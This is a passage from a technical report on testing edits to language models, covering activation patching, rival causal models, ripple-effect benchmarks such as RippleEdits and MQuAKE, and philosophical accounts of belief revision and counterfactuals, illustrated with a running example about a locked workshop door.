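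A third possibility is that the researcher edited the wrong activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) warn in *Interpretability at Scale* that a search that finds no activations matching a causal model could easily have missed them.

Prakash and colleagues ran into a similar problem with stories that state whether one character can see the other's actions. They copied activations from a story in which the character could see into one in which the character couldn't, which should have changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Editing the sentence about visibility worked only in layers 10 to 23, and editing the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In between, neither edit worked. They suggested that the network keeps two copies of the information that have to match, and that each edit had changed only one. When they edited both places at once, the effect appeared from layer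 10 onward. This makes their explanation much more credible, because it predicted the result of a new edit as well as explaining the earlier failures.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, studied models that learn from examples to answer "cat" or "dog" instead of "true" or "false". They hypothesize that the model first works out the answer and then converts it into the required word. If so, copying activations from a run that answers "true" into a run that answers "dog" should produce "cat", which neither run produced on its own. The pattern of mismatches also matters. They say their hypothesis would be weaker if no layer gave the predicted answer, and false if the edits consistently gave results that contradicted it. As in Othello, the result depended on the layer. In Gemma-7B, edits at layers 18 to 20 gave the predicted word at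 least 70% of the time in nearly all settings. Earlier edits mostly left the answer as "dog", and later ones increasingly produced "true".

### Testing rival causal models

Researchers can answer much of this objection by comparing several causal models. If one model predicts the results of the edits and the others don't, a general failure of the edits can't explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues did this with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. They asked it whether a price lay between two limits. One of their causal models checks whether the price is above the lower limit and then whether it is below the upper one. Another calculates the midpoint of the limits and checks whether the price is close enough to it. Both causal models always answer ordinary questions correctly, so those questions can't distinguish them.

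An edit can distinguish a network that checks the lower limit from one that uses the midpoint of the range. Suppose the original question is whether $2 is between $3 and $8, and the edit copies a value from a second question, whether $6 is between $5 and $9. If the network checks the lower limit, the edit copies the result "above the lower limit". Since $2 is also below $8, the answer should change from no to yes. If the network uses the midpoint, the edit copies $7. The original price is $5 away from that, which is more than half the width of the original range ($2.50), so the answer should still be no.

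Wu and colleagues tested four causal models and searched Alpaca's activations for the best match to each. The two that check limits reached an IIA of at least 0.85, Alpaca's accuracy without edits. The other two peaked at about 0.72, which overstates their success because a random choice of directions in the activations already scored about 0.60 for them, compared with 0.50 for the two that check limits.

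The numbering hypothesis for the belief stories has rivals too. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested three hypotheses on lists of people and what they love. In their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what she loves. After the researcher copies the activations into the original run, each hypothesis predicts a different answer:

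| What the copied activations hold | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the person in the question (second) | jam |
| The person in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

Earlier work had found that position explains the answers in short lists, but in lists of 20 it explained only about 20% of the answers for items in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a causal model that combines all three hypotheses and compared its predicted probabilities with the edited network's, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The combined model scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. A tester who relied on position alone would have blamed the edits for a mistake in the causal model.

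Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the combined model's weights to the edited network's outputs and tested it on combinations of positions they had set aside. The model can therefore predict the results of similar edits, but it can't show that those results are correct.

Comparing causal models also can't rule out a model that nobody has thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that there is no systematic way to choose which models to test.

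An average can also hide the cases in which a causal model works. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, looked for groups of inputs in which copying activations between almost any two inputs gives the answer the causal model predicts. They used only questions that the network answered correctly, so that its ordinary errors wouldn't count against the causal model. In lists of ten, a causal model based on position worked well for the first three items and the last, but not for the six in between. A tester can still use that model as a standard near the ends of the list.

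### Misleadingly high scores

Li, Tan and colleagues also tried to edit the language that a network associates with a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Within a group, however, an edit that did nothing would also pass, because the expected answer is still English after the language is copied from one English-speaking city to another. Testers should choose pairs for which the expected answer differs from the original one, as Tao and colleagues did.

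A high IIA may also result from a very flexible search for matching activations. Most researchers limit the search by assuming that a variable corresponds to a few directions in the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead allowed arbitrarily complex functions and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then match any algorithm perfectly. They even reached an IIA of 100% on a language task with randomly initialized models. Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

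This problem doesn't affect the main belief-story results, because Prakash and colleagues copied whole activation vectors, which requires no search. They also searched for a smaller set of directions by training on the answers the causal model predicted. The results from that search would be weaker evidence on their own, but they showed the same pattern.

Researchers may not need to write a full causal model. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only the causal model's answer, not its intermediate steps. In their method, the researcher lists the possible answers and states a rule for how an edit should change the model's answer. For example, a question might have options labeled X, C, P and A, and the rule might be that the edited model should choose the option in the same position as its choice on another question. If it chose the fourth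 option there, the expected answer is "A".

The method doesn't require correct answers, because the unedited model's own choices determine the expected answer. If the model wrongly chose the fourth option on the other question, the expected answer is still "A". On science questions, the method predicted the model's choices, including the wrong ones, better than a version trained on the correct answers. Like a reworded prompt, it therefore tests whether an edit has the intended effect on this particular model.

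## Ripple effects: checking an edit against a database of facts

Researchers can test edits about real people and places without writing a simulator, because public databases already contain many of the answers. Wikidata, a free collaborative database, stores facts as triples (e, r, o) of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). An edit changes or adds an object, and other triples about the same people and places show what else may have to change. Researchers have mostly used this method to test weight edits.

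### Testing the edited sentence

The CounterFact benchmark, built by Meng and colleagues, contains 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Each statement has a true answer o (here, physics) and a new answer o\* (medicine). The efficacy score is the share of edits after which P(o\*) > P(o) for the edited sentence, and the paraphrase score is the same share for rewordings of it. The neighborhood score measures specificity as the share of prompts about neighboring subjects, those with the same true answer, such as other physicists, for which P(o) > P(o\*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

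After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL scored 100.0% on efficacy and 96.4% on paraphrases, up from 22.2% and 24.7%. However, these scores only measure whether the new answer is more probable than the original one. An edit from "physics" to "medicine" passes if the model gives "medicine" a probability of 2% and "physics" 1%, even though other answers share the remaining 97%.

To measure consistency, Meng and colleagues had the edited model write a passage about the subject. A program then compared the words in the passage with those in texts about subjects that really have the new property, giving less weight to common words. For Curie, a passage full of words like "hospital" and "patient" would score well even if it made no sense. Plain further training badly damaged neighboring facts but still scored 40.5 on this measure, close to ROME's 41.9.

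A model can do well on all these measures without drawing any conclusion from the new fact. Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in only one direction. If an edit changes how the model completes "The Space Needle is", the model may still complete a sentence about Seattle's landmark as before, and changing that completion requires a second edit.

### The ripple set of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argue that a test should include the facts that follow from an edit. They represent the model's knowledge as a set K of triples. The ripple set R(δ) of an edit δ contains every triple that the model has to add, change or delete for K to fit the world after the edit. They call the size of this set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a far more severe edit than giving the musician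 Prince another sibling, because it also changes the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else.

Nobody can list R(δ) in full, so their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. The table applies its six criteria to one of their examples, an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings.

| Criterion | Question | Expected answer |
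|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Nicholas? | Tyka Nelson |
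| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Logical generalization relies on rules about relations, in this case that siblinghood runs both ways. In the first kind of composition, the model has to use the edited fact first, to get from Prince to his sibling Nicholas, and then recall Nicholas's profession. In the second kind, it has to identify Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records before it can use the edited fact. Subject aliasing refers to Prince by another name.

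The last two criteria are preservation checks, as this report uses the term. One applies only to relations that allow several objects, and tests whether an added object has replaced the existing ones. The other tests whether unrelated facts about the same subject are unchanged.

### From triples to questions

Cohen and colleagues collected 2,000 facts that had recently changed in Wikidata, 1,000 random facts, and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. These counts add up to 4,000, but they describe the total as 5,000. For the recent facts, the edit teaches the model something true that it had no chance to learn in training. For the others, the edit replaces the object of the fact with a random one of the same type, for example making London the capital of France.

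They limited the benchmark to 54 relations. For each, they wrote a sentence template, a list of other relations that depend on it, and a rule for working out each dependent fact. A program then searches Wikidata for triples to combine with the edit. For Prince, it makes questions of the first compositional kind from each triple about Nicholas, and questions of the second kind from each triple whose object is Prince. Any relation that isn't on the list of dependents should keep its old object. The groups average 19 to 27 questions per edit.

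The evaluation excluded edits that had failed on the edited sentence itself, and questions that relied on facts the unedited model couldn't state. If the model couldn't state Nicholas's profession before the edit, the tester can't learn anything about the edit from a wrong answer about the profession of Prince's sibling. These exclusions left only 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2, but 94% of those about popular subjects for GPT-3. Each combination of model and method was therefore scored on its own set of questions, which makes the scores hard to compare.

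To check quality, they read 200 random questions and found that all were "sound" and 98.5% were grammatical. They call a question sound if its relation suits the things it connects, so a question about the capital of Hillary Clinton would not be sound. This is a much weaker requirement than soundness for an oracle, which would require every expected answer to be correct after the edit.

The edited model writes up to 20 tokens, and its answer counts as correct if they include any of the expected object's names. The three weight-editing methods, including ROME, averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but often did badly on logical generalization. With ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical generalization questions correctly for random facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on facts about popular subjects.

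The best results came from leaving the model's weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average, so the edits caused much of the shortfall, rather than an inability to draw the conclusions. This method is essentially the baseline suggested for Ruth, in which the unedited model reads about the locked door.

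GPT-3 scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular subjects when the prompt stated the edit. In a sample of its answers to logical questions, 49% were some version of "unknown", compared with 28% for LLaMA. These answers count as failures, though declining to answer is sometimes reasonable when the only information given is that Prince has a surprising new sibling.

### Longer chains

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested chains of two to four facts. One question asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. In Wikidata, the creator is Andrew Stanton, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar is in Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E. Another moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, which Wikidata lists as Watt's employer, to Beijing. After both edits, the expected answer is Beijing.

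The test includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a correct answer to any of them counted. Before any edits, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions. After edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts individually but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised its score on the chained questions after ROME edits from 7.4% to 19.9%.

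The 40.5% is a better baseline than 100%, because the model often failed to combine facts even when nobody had edited them. It is still a little too high, because the original questions concern the real world and some of their answers may have appeared directly in the training text, which can't be true of WALL-E and Beijing.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses the same data to find where a two-step answer goes wrong. It scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. If the model gets both facts right but the combined question wrong, the problem is in combining them. If it gets the unedited fact wrong, the edit may have damaged the model's knowledge of that fact.

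An answer key can also go wrong when a tester applies many edits together. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in a standard 3,000-question subset of MQuAKE, edits belonging to other questions had made 998 of the expected answers wrong. If one edit moves Pixar to another city, for example, any other question that relies on Pixar being in Emeryville needs a new answer. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024. A tester who makes several edits should therefore work out every expected answer with all the edits applied.

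### Better scores and harder questions

Some ripple questions require no reasoning. If an edit makes Keir Starmer prime minister of the UK, a model can answer several related questions just by repeating "Keir Starmer". *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) reports that 31.9% of the questions in their RippleEdits test set had answers that appeared word for word in the edit. They also dropped the original filter to test every method on the same questions.

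This clearly separated repetition from reasoning. Further training on the new fact raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions about consequences whose answers appeared in the edit, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the rest. On the rest, the paper's own method, PropMEND, reached 22.4%, the same as stating the fact in the prompt, and MEMIT reached 12.7%. By the share-recovered measure used for the beakers, PropMEND achieved all of the available improvement and MEMIT about 27%.

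The ceiling is only 22.4% because many questions concern obscure people, and a model that doesn't know the names of Starmer's siblings can't name the prime minister's siblings after the edit. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark around well-known places. An edit might introduce a fictional person born in the US, and a question might ask for the currency of that person's country of birth. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the test resembled its training data but 17.7% in the hardest setting, with unfamiliar relations and entities. Because PropMEND had learned from examples of ripple questions, the 64.0% score is weak evidence that it would handle consequences that nobody had thought to include in those examples.

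Scores also vary greatly between versions of the same test. Cohen and colleagues reported 39.1% for MEMIT on the second kind of composition with GPT-2 XL, averaged over their three groups of facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reported 0% for the same method and model on edits about popular subjects. The difference is probably mostly because the teams kept different questions. In *SUIT* (2025), all three methods also scored 0% on this kind of composition, while two of them scored 100% on aliases and preservation.

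The highest recent scores come from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their method scored 72.1% on logical generalization, 58.2% on questions that combine facts, 73.3% on aliases, 72.4% on relation specificity and 63.8% on preservation. Before each edit, they generate a list of related facts that should change and include those in the edit, and they gave the other methods in their comparison the same help. The scores therefore measure how well a model takes in a consistent set of facts more than whether it can work out the consequences of a single one.

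They also define two rates that suit other kinds of edit. Let C be the facts that should change and S the facts that should stay the same:

Positive ripple rate = (number of facts in C with the new correct answer after the edit) / |C|

Negative ripple rate = (number of facts in S that were right before the edit and wrong after it) / |S|

The second rate counts only damage that the edit caused, not facts that the model already got wrong. This favors models that got few of the facts in S right before the edit, because the edit can damage only those few. Dividing by the number of facts that the model originally got right would avoid this. On GPT-J, five earlier methods averaged 62.5% on the positive rate and 64.7% on the negative rate, so they damaged almost two thirds of the facts that they should have preserved.

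### Why edits fail to spread

One explanation is that the edit changes the stored fact but not how later layers use it. To name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, the model must first retrieve "Portugal" and then use it to find the name. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that two-step questions rely on additional middle- and late-layer components that are inactive when the model answers the second step alone.

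They tested this by restricting which weights an edit could change in GPT-2 Large. Changing only the feed-forward networks, where ROME makes its edits, gave 58.9% accuracy on single facts and 26.0% on chains. Changing the components they had traced for each chain gave 73.2% and 67.7%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen connections gave 26.4% and 15.1%, so the choice of components matters. However, they traced the components using a question built from the chain, so the editor needs to know in advance which facts the model must combine.

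This also suggests why the second kind of composition is so difficult. ROME changes how the model responds to the name "Prince", but a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name. By the time the model identifies the founder as Prince, the computation may already be past the layer that holds the new fact.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose a second explanation. For each fact, they compute how every weight would have to change to make the answer more likely. They then measure how similar these changes are for two facts:

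GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is a question, a is its answer, and each gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the model's weights. The more similar the gradients, the better an edit to one fact spread to the other, with a correlation of up to 0.85. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, but a causal link would explain some strange errors. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The completed sentence contradicts the edited fact, but the two have very similar gradients. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks.

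If facts change together because the model stores them in similar ways, an edit will also damage facts that have no logical connection to it. Some researchers use "ripple effect" to mean this damage. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing which facts to check for damage by their similarity to the edited fact inside the model, not by their distance from it in a database. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) likewise warns that checks on facts about the same entity often miss this damage.

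The evidence is mixed on whether choosing test facts by similarity finds more damage than choosing database neighbors. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, each method found more in some settings, so a tester would do best to include both. Huang and colleagues found that facts meant to be preserved were damaged more when the model represented them similarly to the edited fact, while similarity helped with facts that should change, but only up to a point. It may therefore be hard to make an edit spread further without doing more damage.

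### When the database doesn't settle the answer

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their benchmark. It doesn't follow consequences beyond two steps, and Wikidata may be incomplete or out of date. If Wikidata lacked one of Prince's siblings, a model that named that person in answer to the preservation question would be marked wrong. The benchmark also doesn't test distant facts. For example, no question checks that changing the capital of France leaves the population of Poland unchanged. Cohen and colleagues note that it is unclear how a program could decide which facts an edit should affect.

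A more basic problem is that some expected changes are only likely. In their introduction, Cohen and colleagues list Lionel Messi's country of residence among the facts that change when he joins a new team. Later they write only that it might change, which is better. If Messi's team changes from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league has to change too, because the two clubs play in different leagues. He would very probably move to the United States as well, but a player can live across a border from the club or keep a home elsewhere.

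The expected answer can even be less likely than the one it replaces. For the edit that gives DiCaprio Syrian citizenship, Qin and colleagues expect the model to answer that he speaks Arabic. That is a good answer if the edit means that he grew up in Syria, but English is better if he recently acquired a second passport, because people don't forget English when they change citizenship. The triple doesn't specify which of these happened, and a database of actual facts doesn't include how likely each one is.

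The expected answer to the WALL-E question is even stranger, because it assumes that Watt, an 18th-century engineer, created an animated film while employed by the University of Glasgow. If Watt had created WALL-E, he seems at least as likely to have worked for Pixar. The answer would then be Emeryville, which the model would also write if the edit had failed.

Prince's new sibling raises a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues give Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same, but one of their example rules is that siblings have the same mother. Applied to this edit, that rule would change Prince's mother to Nicholas's. Nicholas could instead acquire Prince's mother, or the two could be half-brothers with the same father. At least one of these three has to be true, but the edit doesn't determine which.

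By convention, these benchmarks handle such cases by changing the edited triple, applying a fixed list of rules and leaving the rest of the database as it is. This lets researchers score thousands of edits automatically, and it works well for aliases or the league a team plays in. For less certain consequences, a low score may only mean that the model filled in the unstated details differently. The score would be more informative if it counted only the questions whose answers must change or must stay the same, and excluded those the edit leaves open.

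### Questions for the locked door

No database has an entry for Ruth's workshop, so the tester has to write the questions and answers by hand. *SAKE* (2025), a method for editing facts through activations, relies on a language model or a human expert to write out an edit's logical implications. It then uses them to construct the edit, so a fair test needs different implications.

The edit also needs to specify a time. Suppose the tester decides that the workshop door is locked when Ruth reaches it, but doesn't specify its earlier state. The story could read: *Ruth carried the parcel down the corridor. The office door was open. The workshop door was open. She reached the workshop.* The office door is a similar case that the edit shouldn't affect. The table lists a few questions about the moment when Ruth arrives.

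| Type of check | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | Is the workshop door locked? | No | Yes |
| Logical consequence | Is the workshop door shut? | No | Yes |
| Combined with how locks work | Does Ruth need a key or someone's help to get in through the door? | No | Yes |
| Different subject | Could a cat following Ruth walk in? | Yes | No |
| Negation | Complete: "The workshop door is not …" | locked | open |
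| Neighboring object | Is the office door locked? | No | No |
| Same object, other property | Which room is behind the door that Ruth has reached? | The workshop | The workshop |
| Same person, other property | What is Ruth carrying? | A parcel | A parcel |
| Left open | Does Ruth have a key? | No set answer | No set answer |
| Left open | Who locked the door? | Doesn't apply | No set answer |

An edit that only makes the word "locked" more likely would probably pass the first question but fail the one about negation. An edit that pushes the model toward answering "yes" would pass the first three but make the model wrongly say that the office door is locked. The question about the cat is useful because its answer changes in the opposite direction and doesn't contain the word "locked".

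After a weight edit, the tester can ask each question in a fresh prompt, but an activation edit disappears at the end of the run. In a GPT model, activations for the story don't depend on any text that comes later. The tester can therefore run the story once, edit its activations, save them and continue from that point with each question, so that every question tests the same edit. If the tester recomputed the edit for each question, each score would describe a different edit, which could be tuned to that question's answer.

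Each question also needs its own continuation. If the model has already answered that the door is locked, it can answer the next question consistently by drawing on that earlier answer, even if the edit no longer has any effect.

Cao and colleagues instead want a short-lived activation edit to act like a lasting fact, so they reapply it whenever a detector classifies a question as being about the edited fact. Otherwise the original model answers. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this method got 99% of edited facts and 91% of paraphrases right on CounterFact. On RippleEdits questions about popular subjects, it scored only 7% and 25% on the two kinds of composition. A detector like this would undermine the test of Ruth's door, because if it switched the edit off for the question about the office, a correct answer would not show that the edit had not affected the office door.

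The tester should drop any question that the unedited model gets wrong when the story itself says the workshop door was locked. As Liu and colleagues' criticism of RippleEdits suggests, the tester should decide which questions to drop before looking at any edited outputs and use the same remaining questions for every edit.

Suppose all the questions are kept, and the edited model gets four of the five changed answers right but answers that the office door is locked. Its positive ripple rate is 80%, and its negative ripple rate is about 33%. With so few questions, a single answer changes either rate a lot, so a real test would need many stories with different rooms, people and objects.

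The last two questions don't count toward either rate. The tester can still compare how often the model gives Ruth a key after the edit and after the reworded story. Neither frequency is the correct one, but a large difference would suggest that the edit changed something besides the lock.

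## A synthetic corpus with known probabilities: a Bayesian model as the standard

Whether Ruth has a key has no set answer, but some answers are more reasonable than others. Most people don't carry keys to every room they visit, so a good model would give her one only some of the time. The expected output is therefore best given as a probability, which a database of facts can't supply. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that, besides lacking data, researchers haven't defined what an edited model should believe. They list twelve open problems, then build a small artificial world in which a Bayesian model, which adjusts probabilities as evidence comes in, gives the expected probability after each edit.

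### Why the correct output is hard to define

One problem is that the right conclusion depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black, which sounds absurd. How much it counts depends on how many objects remain unseen. If only one is left and every raven so far has been black, learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions are left, the apple counts for almost nothing. Two rational people with different beliefs about how many objects remain can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation.

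Similarly, in the case of Ruth's door, a model that associates workshops with self-locking doors might predict that someone is inside, while one that associates locking up with leaving would predict an empty room. Hase and colleagues recommend checking a model's background beliefs before treating a surprising output as a mistake.

An edit can also be consistent with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and it's unclear how probable it should be that Obama is American. Edits that only deny a fact leave especially many possibilities. If the UK prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible homes and little reason to prefer one.

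For some edits, people can't even list the possibilities. If a model is edited to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, for example, it's unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues would like to test edits this extreme because they show whether a method can change a model's core beliefs, but nobody can work out what should follow from them. A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing a detailed scenario that specifies the possible world.

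Most editing methods also receive no context, only a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". People who hear a claim consider who made it and why. Developers may want a model to accept any correction they make but doubt the same claim from an untrustworthy user, so the correct response depends on the source. *BeliefShift* (2026) makes a similar distinction in conversations, using a score that separates belief changes caused by new evidence from those caused by a model's bias.

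It is hard to get the missing probabilities by asking people. Suppose an edit adds that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. Estimating how likely the species is to be venomous takes expertise, and experts may reasonably disagree. People are also often bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty. Combining their answers is difficult too. If five readers say there is a 90% chance that Ruth has a key and five say 10%, the average is 50%, a probability that none of them gave.

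Even when testers agree on what the probability should be, they have to decide how to measure the model's. A model might assign "Cowboy Carter" an output probability of 80% as the name of Beyoncé's latest album, or it might always write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the output probability to 95% may not change how confident the model sounds when it writes about the album.

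Other problems concern whether a language model has beliefs to edit at all. A model trained on the writing of many people may imitate different authors in different contexts, so it's unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. When an edit doesn't spread to related facts, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to reproduce its training text.

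### Learning that the door is locked, or locking it

Philosophers faced similar questions about conditionals, such as "if the door is locked, Ruth will knock". They usually start from a test that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929. As *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes it, we add the first half of the conditional to our beliefs, make the smallest changes needed to keep them consistent, and accept the conditional if the second half is then true. In this example, we would add "the door is locked", drop "the door is open" and check whether "Ruth knocks" follows.

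The result depends on how beliefs support each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't. Two language models could likewise give the same answers before an edit and different but correct answers afterward.

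Language models can also revise too much. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) used invented candidates and fixed rules for choosing between them, so the correct choice was known. Models tended to change an answer when support for it was withdrawn, even if the answer was still justified. Abe would make the same mistake by giving up on Smith's vote.

Ramsey's test doesn't specify whether the new fact is news about how things already were or a change in the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, call the first revision and the second update. The difference matters if Ruth knows that exactly one of two doors, the workshop's or the office's, is open and the other is locked:

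- She learns that the workshop door is locked. The office door must then be open, so she can walk into the office.
- Someone sends a robot to make sure that the workshop door is locked, whatever state it was in. The office door might be open or locked, because the workshop door might have been the open one.
- She sees someone shut the workshop door and lock it. The workshop door must have been the open one, so the office door is locked.

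In all three cases the workshop door ends up locked, but what Ruth should believe about the office door is different each time.

The case with the robot follows Katsuno and Mendelzon's own example, in which either a book or a magazine is on a table and a robot puts the book on the floor. Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, writes the two operations as follows:

Revision: [K ∗ φ] = min([φ], ≤ᴋ)

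Update: [K ⋄ φ] = the union, over every world w in [K], of min([φ], ≤w)

Here [K] is the set of possible worlds that fit the original beliefs K, [φ] is the set of worlds in which the new fact is true, and min selects the closest worlds in [φ]. Revision measures closeness from the beliefs as a whole, so it keeps the world in which the workshop was locked from the start and discards the other. Update starts from each world in [K] separately, finds the closest world with the workshop locked, and keeps all the results.

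Aravanis also proved that Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules allow some updates that give the same odd result as revision, where the magazine ends up on the table though nobody moved it. The proposed remedy is an extra rule that an update must not change anything irrelevant to the new fact, which is similar to a preservation check.

The case in which Ruth watches the door being locked is adapted from Lang's *Belief Update Revisited*, where the example has two people and an office. Update is the right operation only when the new fact means "make this true", and Lang rejects the common summary that revision is for a fixed world and update for a changing one. Ruth's world changes as she watches, but she should revise her beliefs because she has made an observation. An activation edit resembles the robot's case, since the researcher sets the door's state whatever it was before. But the model has no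 indication of how the door came to be locked, so it could reasonably respond as if it had made an observation.

### If the door had been locked

The tester may instead want to know how the story would have gone if the door had been locked. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) holds that "if A were true, C would be true" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but not C. Which similarities count depends on the context. For ordinary conversation, Lewis's first priority is to avoid widespread violations of the laws of nature, the second is to match the actual facts exactly for as long as possible, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity to the actual facts matters little or not at all.

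The closest world with a locked door is therefore one that matches the original story until shortly before Ruth arrives. Then some small change leaves the door locked and events take their normal course, so Ruth can't just walk in. We could make the ending more like the original by adding a fluke that breaks the lock as she touches the handle, but under Lewis's priorities that world would be less close. So a preservation check shouldn't compare everything after the edit with the original story, because the version with the broken lock would score higher.

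Lewis accepts that there may be several ways to get from the actual past to the changed present, with no fact about which one would have happened. This supports not scoring the question of who locked the door.

People sometimes reason from a supposition back to its causes, which Lewis calls backtracking. Suppose Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, that would mean they hadn't quarreled, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks we normally hold the past fixed, although some conversations invite backtracking.

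The facts that come after the edit matter too. Pearl compares "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which most people accept, with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which few do. We judge the first by keeping the fact that Kennedy died, and the second by going back, changing what Oswald did and working out what happens next.

Suppose Ruth's story also says that the caretaker always locks the workshop just before going home, and that the parcel was on the workbench an hour after Ruth arrived. The table shows how the expected answers depend on what the edit means.

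| Meaning of the edit | Is the caretaker still in the building when Ruth arrives? | Is the parcel on the workbench an hour later? |
|---|---|---|
| The door was in fact locked (revision) | Probably not | Yes, so Ruth got it in some other way |
| A robot locks the door as Ruth approaches (update) | Yes | Probably not |
| The door would have been locked, with the earlier past unchanged | Probably | Probably not |
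| The door would have been locked, with backtracking | No | Probably not |

If the caretaker is still there, "she went to ask for the key" is a good continuation, but if not, "she decided to come back in the morning" is better. A tester can't mark either continuation wrong without first choosing a row.

Philosophy doesn't provide a ready-made method for making these choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals notes that similarity theories were first developed to study the logic of conditionals, and that attempts to use them to decide particular cases have met intense criticism. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's theory fails to keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases. Lewis also points out that keeping the past and changing the present works only for a supposition about a particular time. "If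 gravity went by the inverse cube of distance" isn't about a particular time, and neither are many edits to lasting facts. If an edit moves Rome to France, it's unclear which part of Rome's past should stay the same.

### Building a world from Wikidata

Hase and colleagues avoid these difficulties by choosing the world's rules themselves. They took entities and relations from Wikidata and arranged ten relations in five pairs, so that one property in each pair affects the other. For example, a person's school affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. They chose the pairs based on how often the relations occur together, so some pairs are less natural, such as a sport affecting a time zone.

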